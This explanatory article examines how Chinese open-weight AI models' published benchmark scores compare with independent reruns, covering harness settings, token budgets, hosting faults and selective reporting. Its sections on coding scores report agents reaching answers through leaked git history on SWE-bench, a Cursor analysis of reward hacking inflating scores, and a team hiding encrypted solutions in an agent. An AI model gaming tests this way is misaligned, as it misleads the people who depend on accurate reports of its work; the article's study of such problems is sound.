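# Chinese open-weight AI models: published benchmark scores, independent tests and the gap to the frontier

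## How a benchmark score is made and how it can mislead

An AI model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its output. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, while a closed model runs only on its developer's service or that of a licensed host. Meta's Llama models used to lead the open-weight field, but Lambert observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that all the open models people argued about in the year to February 2026 came from China. Chinese developers publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. These scores tend to put the models close to the frontier, which is the best performance of any publicly released model at the time, but outside testers often put them further back.

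More than a dozen Chinese organisations release open-weight models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025). Five come up most often in the argument over scores. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup, released V4.1-Flash in September and rates it above its earlier flagship, V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). Moonshot AI, of Beijing, opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has published the weights of GLM-5.3 but has set no date for those of the newer GLM-5.4, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Alibaba has kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed, as Stan reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026), and released the weights of a much smaller model,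 Qwen4-35B-A3B, in December. MiniMax, of Shanghai, unveiled M4 on 3 December and hopes to publish its weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).

Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax have not yet released the weights of their newest flagship models. Chinese models are therefore no longer all open-weight, and a headline score may belong to a model that a buyer cannot run on its own machines.

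Buyers care about the scores because they are accepting less ability in exchange for a lower price and more control. The House Homeland Security Committee, in a November 2026 report written with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving American companies to Chinese models. Governments care because they plan around the gap between Chinese models and the frontier. The same report warns that officials can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Even true claims can be hard to interpret. MiniMax places M4 at the frontier of "Chinese and open-source models", which is compatible with the model's rank of 15th among 45 systems in independent testing by Vals AI, according to ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026).

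### From tasks to a number

A tester starts with a set of tasks and a rule for marking them. The tasks might be exam questions with known answers, or software bugs with automated checks that pass only once the bug is fixed. The model works on the tasks inside a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and token budget the tester uses to run the benchmark. A token is a fragment of a word, and the budget caps how many the model may read or write. The tester marks the answers and averages the marks to get the score.

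A benchmark score can depend as much on the harness, the software and tools a model runs with, as on the model itself. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions. Without tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 56.3 on it and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scores 36.8, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. With search and code execution, Opus 5 scores 63.6 and DeepSeek 63.9. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first measures roughly what the models know and can work out unaided, and the second measures what they can do with a browser and a computer. Readers who see only the first pair of scores will think the gap between the models is much larger than readers who see only the second.

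Token budgets affect scores because reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and a tight cap stops some of them before they finish. Xataka reports that on KingBench 4, GLM-5.4 used about 15 times as many tokens as Google's Gemini 4 Neon and took 431 minutes to Gemini's 109. A small budget would therefore hurt GLM-5.4's score far more than Gemini's, while with no limit the score wouldn't reflect the extra tokens and time GLM-5.4 used.

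A score also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Careful testers run every task several times and average the results, while a more generous method counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. With four independent attempts per task, a model with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would score about 50% under the first method and about 94% under the second, since 1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.94.

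Small differences between scores can also be due to chance. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n independent tasks, the standard error of a single run is about √(p(1−p)/n). For 500 tasks and a rate of 75%, that is roughly two percentage points. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1, Alibaba's launch charts show Qwen4-Max at 75.7, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 75.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 75.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. Unless the test is very large or Alibaba repeated it many times, these differences are too small to rank the four models.

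Many headline figures average several benchmarks into one index, which can hide one terrible result among many good ones. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the American institute Ai2, distrusts these indexes and has argued for reporting the scores of Ai2's own models without averaging.

### Five ways a score can mislead

A published score can be wrong, or it can be right and still mislead. Critics of Chinese developers, and of American ones, allege five different things:

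1. The number is false: a developer prints 80% where its own run of the test gave 72%.
2. The score comes from settings that users do not get: Alibaba measured Qwen4-Max's published scores at "xhigh" reasoning effort, while its service runs at "high" unless the customer changes it, according to TecAdmin.
3. The developer picks the benchmarks that suit its model: Moonshot's figures put Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on 16 of 37 tests, CafeF reports, so a chart of those 16 alone would show an unbroken run of wins.
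4. The model has met the test in training, or has practised for it: a mathematics problem and its solution sit on a web page that went into the training data (contamination), or the developer trains the model on thousands of imitations of the problem.
5. The model exploits a flaw in the test: a coding agent finds the accepted fix in the project's version history and copies it in.

Any of these can inflate a score, making a model look stronger than it does in fair, independently controlled testing. Misreporting is narrower. It means publishing a number that the stated test did not produce, or hiding how the number was obtained. Flattering settings are misreporting only if the developer conceals them, and Alibaba's use of "xhigh" is public. A selective chart may contain only accurate numbers. Contamination and exploits can happen without anyone at the company knowing, because web crawls pick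 up test questions by accident and nobody reads every transcript of a long evaluation. A developer that finds out and still publishes the score without disclosing the problem is misreporting.

It is often hard to tell from the outside which of these has happened. Developers who release weights usually keep the training data private, as CafeF notes, so nobody else can search it for test questions. Early in 2026, for example, users complained that Alibaba had tuned Qwen 3.5 to the benchmarks and that the model behaved strangely on unfamiliar tasks. Lambert took the complaints seriously but thought that implementation errors on Alibaba's own service might explain some of the strangeness. In that case, the published scores could have been genuine even though users got poor results.

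Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 with maximum thinking effort as the default and added lighter modes later, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Early customers therefore got the strongest mode without asking for it. Moonshot also conceded that K3 trailed the best closed models overall, though it based that judgement on its own suite of tests.

None of this is unique to China. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that comparisons between models generally rely heavily on scores reported by the developers. They also note that many leading models scored differently from what their developers had reported when the US government's main body for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the tests itself.

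### Public, semi-private and private tests

Whether a developer can train towards a test depends on who has seen the questions. Anyone can read the questions of a public test, and usually the answers too, so outsiders can check a reported score, but developers can also train on the questions, deliberately or not. A private test's questions stay with the tester, which prevents direct contamination, but everyone else has to trust the tester's marking. A semi-private test has unpublished questions that some outside parties know, such as a company that paid for them or one whose servers received them during an earlier evaluation.

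Testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's computers. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, or rent it from a host that promises to keep no data, so the developer never sees the questions. If questions leak through testing, the leak therefore mostly favours closed models and makes open ones look further behind than they are. A host can also install an open model badly and lower its score without anyone noticing, which makes the gap look too wide as well.

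Keeping test questions private helps, and testers have been moving that way. Developers can still practise the general type of question, though, and most popular types are well known. By November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had rebuilt its widely quoted Intelligence Index so that labs could not train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

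### Measuring the gap in months

Different tests use different scales, so researchers often express the gap between two models as time. The lag at a given date is the number of months since a closed model first reached the score that the best open-weight or Chinese model has on that date. For an open-weight model, researchers measure the lag up to the day the weights come out, which for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 days after the service opened.

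OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks when it came out 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025 (release log, DeepSeek 2026). The engineer Sebastian Raschka gives the same lag in his analysis of open models, summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

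Someone in January 2025 could measure the 4.3 months by checking the age of the closed model that the best open model had just matched. In September 2024, the same 4.3 months was the time open models still needed to match the best closed model, but nobody could know that yet.

Researchers can measure the backward-looking lag on the day an open model comes out. They can't measure the forward-looking lag for today's frontier until an open model matches it, and estimates based on past cases are biased. Among the most recent closed models, only those that open developers matched quickly have been matched at all, so a list of completed catch-ups makes recent waits look shorter than they are.

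Forecasting from a backward-looking lag is risky. In *Prediction*, a post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, Dborin measured that lag on Artificial Analysis's index and forecast that a frontier-level open model would come out on 3 December 2026. MiniMax launched M4 that day, but without its weights, and Mediasat reported that the company admitted M4 lagged well behind the best models outside China. The best downloadable model was still about three months behind by Raschka's count.

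### Why points and months can disagree

If the scores of the best closed model and the best open model are plotted as two lines over time, the gap in points is the vertical distance between the lines and the lag is the horizontal distance. Epoch AI's *open weights vs closed weights models* reports an average lag of 3 months on the research group's own composite index, or around 7 points, which is about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

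If closed models' scores rise steadily by r points a month, the gap in points is r times the lag in months. If closed models gain 3 points a month and open models are 6 months behind, the gap is 18 points. If closed models then speed up to 6 points a month and the lag falls to 4 months, the gap grows to 24 points. An article could accurately report either that the lag has shrunk by two months or that the gap has widened by six points.

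Near the top of a test, a gap of a few points can mean a long delay. Closed models might go from 50% to 90% in eight months and then need a year to get from 90% to 95%, because the last questions are very hard or have faulty answer keys. An open model that was 20 points behind during those eight months was four months behind. If it scores 90% when closed models reach 95%, it is only five points behind but a year late.

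Points are also worth different amounts on different tests. On GDPx, a set of professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12% and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 5.4%, according to CafeF. The gap looks small, at 6.6 points, yet DeepSeek finished less than half as many tasks. (It also cost about $0.94 a task, against $51.41 for Opus 5.5.)

A lag also grows as time passes between releases. On the day its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old, according to Raschka's figures in HeadTopics. By 3 December that closed model was 93 days old and no open model had done better, so the lag had grown by 29 days even though Kimi's score had not changed.

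## Rerunning the developers' own tests

The most direct way to catch a false score is to run the same test on the same model. Epoch AI did this for eight developers with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts get right and most other people get wrong. For each developer, it took the best model from 2023 to 2025 that it had tested and compared its own score with the published one.

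| Model (developer) | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Published minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
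| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2407 (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

The two Chinese developers' published scores are the closest to Epoch's measurements, and DeepSeek's is slightly lower than Epoch's. All five American developers published scores 0.5 to 2.8 points higher than Epoch measured. Mistral, the only European company, had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's result that Mistral endorsed.

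### What the GPQA comparison could miss

Epoch checked whether luck could explain each difference. It treated its own measurement as the model's true score, and its standard error as the ordinary scatter of honest results around that score. For Qwen 3 the calculation is:

z = (71.1 − 70.7) / 2.7 ≈ 0.15

If Alibaba's number were accurate, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 88% of the time. Epoch's threshold for a significant difference was 5%, which requires a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. No model came close to that threshold, and the z-scores furthest from zero were Meta's at 1 and Mistral's at −1.

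Alibaba's published score would have had to be wrong by 5.3 points, or about ten of the 198 questions, to reach 1.96 with a standard error of 2.7. Alibaba could have published 75.9 and still passed the test. If a developer added three points to its score, the test would catch it only about one time in five.

Pooling the models reduces the uncertainty a little. The eight differences average +0.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent, so these developers are unlikely to have exaggerated by much more than 2.5 points on average. For DeepSeek and Alibaba alone the average is +0.1, but with only two models the standard error is 2.1, so they could still have exaggerated by a few points.

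Epoch's standard error of 2.7 points is probably larger than this comparison needs. Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results. With 16 runs, random variation in the answers would contribute less than one point, so most of the standard error must reflect which questions happen to be in the test. Alibaba and Epoch used the same questions, so that part of the uncertainty should mostly cancel out. A comparison that accounted for this could have detected smaller differences, provided the developers had also averaged many runs. It would hardly have changed the conclusion about the Chinese models, whose published and rerun scores differ by less than half a point.

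The comparison is limited more by its scope than by its statistics. Epoch tested one model per developer on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, which is among the easiest to rerun because its questions have four options, one right answer and require no tools. Epoch noted that a developer could inflate its score by asking the model each question many times and submitting the most common answer, but found no evidence of this. A rerun cannot detect whether a model saw the questions in training, because that would raise its score in the rerun too.

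### CAISI's reruns of 2026 models

Two newer Chinese models have passed similar checks. In April, CAISI (2026) downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights, ran them on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and matched DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond. CAISI did the same for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a high-school mathematics competition (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

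CAISI's GPQA scores are very close to the published ones. AlphaNeural, a site whose table appears to copy Z.ai's, lists 91.2 for GLM-5.2 and 90.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI measured 91.4 and 90.4, each with a standard error of about 2 points. AlphaNeural's table also lists 99.2 for GLM-5.2 on AIME 2026, which CAISI confirmed without publishing its own figure.

CAISI reran these tests to check its own setup, not to audit the developers. It wanted to make sure that it had installed the models correctly, and that the compressed version of GLM-5.2 it used, which Z.ai also seems to serve to customers, worked about as well as the full one. If a score had come out low, CAISI would presumably have looked for a fault in its setup first. GPQA is also a weak check now, because strong models score close together near the top. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model on most of CAISI's other tests, scored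 90.9.

GLM-5.2's mathematics scores also depend on the prompt. Z.ai supplies one that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI used this prompt for its mathematics benchmarks and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. Z.ai published the prompt, but a customer who types in only the problem may get worse answers than the scores suggest.

A developer can publish accurate scores for a model that is well behind the frontier. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result, but in the same evaluation it used tests that DeepSeek had not chosen and estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

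### Coding scores are harder to reproduce

Two careful testers can get quite different scores from the same model on a coding benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix 500 real bugs from public software projects. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold, the part of the harness that gives the agent its tools and instructions, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A rerun that comes out ten points lower with a different scaffold therefore doesn't show that the published score is false.

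CAISI's own SWE-bench Verified results tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to its prompts, scaffold and token budget. It measured 75.3 for GLM-5.2 and 73.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, against 81.0 for GPT-5.5 and 87.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Every model ran under the same conditions, so the comparison between them is more informative than the individual scores. But Epoch found that the choice of scaffold matters most for weaker models, so a plain scaffold may widen the gap between Chinese models and the frontier.

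In February 2026 the maintainers of SWE-bench tested the current generation of models with the same simple agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results because they did not come from the labs. A run like this can rank the models fairly, but it can't show whether a developer reported its own score honestly unless the developer used the same agent.

In LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models*, a leaderboard site takes a broader and rougher approach. It compares the coding scores that developers reported for 49 models with independent test results and users' votes. The two agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. The site then estimates how far each model's reported scores run ahead of what the independent evidence would predict, in standardised units:

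| Developer | Models compared | Average claim gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 4 | +0.45 |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | +0.43 |
| Meituan | 4 | +0.32 |
| Anthropic | 9 | +0.05 |
| OpenAI | 9 | −0.10 |
| Alibaba | 4 | −0.21 |

This is weak evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot somewhat overstate their coding scores and that Alibaba does not. The site has only a handful of models from each Chinese developer, and it measures each gap from a regression line. In an ordinary regression the gaps average zero across all the models, so some developers will land above the line even if every reported score is accurate.

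Developers also sometimes skip tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks could score from 71.6% to 76.2% on the full set, depending on its results on the other 23. That range is wide enough to change a model's place in a close ranking, even when the developer discloses the omission.

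### Scores that developers had to correct

IQuestLab, the AI research arm of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, had to correct a benchmark score at the start of 2026. It released the IQuest-Coder-V1 models on 1 January and announced 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, according to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026). That was a very high score for a model with only 40 billion parameters. It would have beaten Claude Opus 4.5, for which *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later listed 80.9%.

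The agent had been looking up the answers in the projects' history. For each task, the tester gives the agent a copy of a software project from before someone fixed the bug. Git, the program programmers use to track changes, keeps a project's history in a hidden folder. In IQuestLab's copies, that folder still contained later changes, including the fixes. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* credits the discovery to a developer who posts as Xeophon. By 4 January IQuestLab had rerun the test in the official environment and lowered the score to 76.2%, or 26 fewer solved tasks out of 500.

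This looks like carelessness rather than fraud. IQuestLab had used outdated copies of the test environment, and members of the SWE-bench team said on Hacker News that the leak was a bug in their own code, which they had since patched. One of them added that it seemed to affect only recent models, perhaps because training had rewarded them for finding shortcuts. IQuestLab had also published the records of its test runs, which one commenter in another Hacker News discussion saw as a reason to assume an honest mistake. The error would have been much harder to find if IQuestLab had kept those records private, so counting public corrections will make open developers look worse than secretive ones.

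Independent testers can close this loophole. Epoch AI says in *SWE-bench Verified* that it deletes all project history from after the original bug report and blocks network access while the agent works.

Yang and colleagues give the corrected score, 76.2%, for the "Loop" version of the 40-billion-parameter model, which passes its input through the same layers twice. The ordinary version scored 70.4%, yet its download page, IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1-40B-Instruct*, leads with 76.2%. The page also advertises 81.1% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, but that score belongs to another version, which reasons at length before answering. The ordinary version got 46.9%. The page presents these as results for the whole model family, so they aren't false, but readers could easily mistake them for the ordinary version's scores.

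American models' coding scores have fallen further under stricter conditions. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, reran SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, without the project histories or most internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor no longer treats its standard score on that benchmark as reliable. The rerun isn't equivalent to IQuestLab's, where the drop was 5.2 points, because Cursor also stopped the models from finding fixes online.

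Some corrections involve deliberate cheating. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, lists cases that its organisers found on their leaderboard. The company OpenBlock first submitted results for its agent OB-1 with altered time limits, and said it had not known this was against the rules. OpenBlock later hid encrypted solutions inside the agent, and the organisers removed it from the leaderboard. OpenBlock apologised publicly. Teams that build agents around a model can therefore corrupt a leaderboard without any involvement from the model's developer.

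### Published scores from versions that users do not get

The best-known American case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. Meta advertised a very high rating on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The rating belonged to an experimental chat version, as Meta said in its announcement, but the downloadable weights were for a different version. Arena then tested the downloadable version and ranked it far lower. It also said that Meta had not followed the site's policy as Arena understood it.

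Meta's GPQA score for Maverick, by contrast, was within Epoch's margin of error, as the table above shows. A successful rerun of one benchmark therefore gives little assurance about a developer's other scores, especially if those came from a different version of the model. As in the Arena episode, the scores advertised on the IQuestLab download page don't match the downloadable model.

Moonshot has published scores from a "Heavy" mode, which it introduced with Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. Eight copies of the model work on the same question in parallel, and a further pass combines their answers. Moonshot labelled these scores as Heavy, but customers couldn't use the mode through its API at the time, and anyone who downloaded the weights would have had to build it themselves.

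Running a model eight times helps because it makes a model that is usually right more consistent. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. Taking the majority answer from eight runs, with a coin toss to settle ties, raises that to about 71%. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to about 29%. Moonshot's method may gain more than a vote would, because the model can read all eight attempts and judge their reasoning. It uses at least eight times as much computing for every question.

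It's fair to compare Kimi's Heavy scores with those of similar American products, such as xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, which also runs several agents at once. Comparing them with a single run of another model would give Kimi an unfair advantage. The same goes for Alibaba's "xhigh" scores for Qwen4-Max, though customers can at least switch that setting on.

### When the host makes a model look worse

A retest can also understate an open-weight model's score if the hosting company has set it up badly. To measure this effect, Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each, with everything else unchanged.

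For Z.ai's GLM-4.6, results from 15 hosts ranged from around 80% to under 40%, according to The Decoder. Together and Fireworks were near the top, while Mancer and AtlasCloud were at the bottom. The gap was too large to reflect differences in the model's ability. Some hosts rejected requests because they were receiving too many, others returned empty or unfinished answers, and several cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised.

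In this test, Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then counted those questions as wrong. If a host fails on a share f of the questions, regardless of difficulty, a model that would otherwise score 80% scores 80% × (1 − f). A score of 40% would therefore mean that the host returned no usable answer to about half the questions. Epoch makes sure that no such errors remain in its public benchmark results, except in extreme cases, so the low figures for GLM-4.6 show what a careless tester might publish.

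Even the route to a host can affect test results. Fireworks did well when Epoch called it directly, but it returned errors and cut-off answers when Epoch reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. OpenRouter paid for the requests Epoch made on its platform. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had similar trouble because it needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, and some hosts don't allow that many.

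Hosting bugs affect new models most. Epoch found that hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than Qwen3, an older model, and hosts usually fix such bugs over time. A bad host is most likely to lower an independent score in the days after a release, when public interest is highest. The developer's own service could act as a reference, but testers with private questions may not want to send them to the developer.

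The interface can lower a score even when the host is working properly. MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, through its own programming interface than through the standard one that most testing software uses. This is probably because the standard interface often discards a model's earlier reasoning between steps, so the model has to work out its plan again each time it uses a tool. The figure comes from MiniMax, which has an interest in steering customers to its own interface. OpenAI claims a smaller gain from its newer interface, of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified.

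CAISI avoids most of these problems by running the weights on its own servers and preserving the model's reasoning, as the developers recommend. Its GPQA scores also match the published ones, which rules out any major fault in the installation. But GPQA consists of separate questions, so it could miss a fault that appears only after dozens of steps with tools and lowers a model's scores on long coding and cybersecurity tasks.

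## Developers' chosen tests against a list fixed in advance

Choosing which tests to report can reverse a comparison between two models even when every score is accurate and reproducible. Suppose a model trails a rival by 4 points on average across all possible tests, and the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 points. The model beats its rival on about 31% of the tests. If its developer publishes only the half of the tests on which the model does best against its rival, the model wins about 62% of the published tests and leads by 2.4 points on average.

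Testers can guard against selective choice of tests by fixing their list before they see any results. CAISI says it did this when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran a similar evaluation of GLM-5.2 in the summer, and several outside testers have scored Kimi K3.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares 22 of V4 Pro's scores with those of competing models. According to CAISI, these scores make V4 Pro look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The scores below are percentages.

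| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 | 87 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74 | 72 | 79 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 | 92 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 74 | 79 | 81 | 73 |
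| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44 | 60 | 78 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 | – |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 46 | 71 | 32 |

V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6, or slightly ahead, in science and mathematics. On PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges, it trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points and GPT-5.5 by more than 30. In PortBench, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and CAISI scores the new version by the share of hidden test cases it passes. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because its run had technical problems.

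CAISI's GPQA score matched DeepSeek's, but its SWE-bench Verified scores were lower. DeepSeek reported 80.6 for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, while CAISI's scores were about 7 points lower for V4 Pro and about 2 points lower for Opus.

Part of that difference may come from the token budget. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per bug, counting output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a much looser limit of 500 steps. An agent rereads its context at every step, so a 500-step run with an average context of 100,000 tokens would take in 50 million tokens, which count as a million at the 2% rate, twice CAISI's cap. Few bugs need close to 500 steps, but an agent that needs many steps will lose more from a cap than one that needs few.

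DeepSeek claimed less for V4 Pro than its table might suggest, concluding that the model's reasoning trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months" and that it does slightly worse than closed models as an agent. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on only 8 of the 21 tests for which both have scores, and it beats GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17, with one tie. On Apex, a set of very hard maths problems, it scored 38.3 to GPT-5.4's 54.1. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations read this as an admission that V4 Pro matched models about half a year old.

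DeepSeek and CAISI disagree about the gap to the frontier, which DeepSeek puts at three to six months and CAISI at eight. CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores, and DeepSeek did not claim it.

The table also does not look like a collection of flattering results. DeepSeek reported V4 Pro's score of 67.9 on the original Terminal-Bench 2.0, although the model scored about 72 on a corrected subset. However, DeepSeek gave the model's strongest mode a special mathematics prompt that asked for a rigorous proof of every answer, and it printed the prompt in the report. The table has no test of hacking, abstract puzzles or rewriting whole programs.

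CAISI drew a sharper contrast than its full results justify. It compared a chart of DeepSeek's chosen tests with a chart of tests from its own list on which V4 Pro lags, such as PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges. CAISI had fixed the whole list in advance, but it chose the tests in the second chart by their results. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and the three mathematics tests, which are also missing from DeepSeek's report, so the charts alone misleadingly suggest that V4 Pro does badly wherever DeepSeek did not report a score.

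CAISI tested a preview version, which DeepSeek replaced with an official release in August. CAISI's scores don't apply to the official release, which DeepSeek describes as much better at agentic work and broadly competitive with the strongest closed models.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai made a bolder claim in June. It placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption", in a passage that CAISI quotes next to its own findings. CAISI's results, with Mythos Preview as the strongest American model in the comparison, were:

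| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
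| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, a gap too large to be chance. The two scores have standard errors of 4.5 and 4.0 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(4.5² + 4.0²) ≈ 6.0 points, less than a third of the gap. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro, and it also trails Opus 4.6, which scored 60 on the same test in CAISI's earlier evaluation.

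The mathematics tests hardly separate these models, because they have only 30, 55 and 58 problems and every model solves nearly all of them. On PUMaC, which has 55 problems, GLM-5.2 solved one fewer than Opus 4.8. Without Z.ai's recommended prompt, which raised its scores by 5 to 10%, GLM-5.2 would come last on all three tests. CAISI gives no such figure for the other models, which might also lose points under a different prompt.

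Z.ai had evidence for its claim. Its launch post, *GLM-5.2*, reports that the model scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 85.0 for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported that it came one point behind Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, a set of engineering projects that can take dozens of hours. Some outside results were just as good. People who compared web pages on Arena ranked GLM-5.2 second to Claude Fable 5, and it narrowly beat Opus 4.8 on PostTrainBench, where an agent improves smaller AI models, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

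Z.ai also published weaker results that its summary sentence about Opus 4.7 and 4.8 does not reflect. Moonshot AI later copied several of GLM-5.2's scores from Z.ai's launch post into its own comparison with other models. On the coding test DeepSWE, GLM-5.2 scored 46.2 and Opus 4.8 scored 59.0. On ProgramBench, they scored 63.7 and 71.9.

Z.ai and CAISI tested slightly different claims. Z.ai compared the models at similar token use, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at maximum thinking and let each model use any number of tokens below a common ceiling. A model that is competitive at equal token use can fall behind when its rival uses more tokens. That could account for some of the gap on long tasks, though 19 points is a lot to explain this way.

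### Kimi K3

Moonshot published the longest list. Its July launch post for Kimi K3 has 35 scores, from 30 different tests, because five tests appear twice, with and without tools. The Substack writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted how often K3 came out ahead: 30 times against Opus 4.8, 19 against GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 against Fable 5. The wins are spread unevenly across the types of test in Moonshot AI's table:

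| Type of test | Scores | K3 ahead of Opus 4.8 | K3 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol | K3 ahead of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agentic | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
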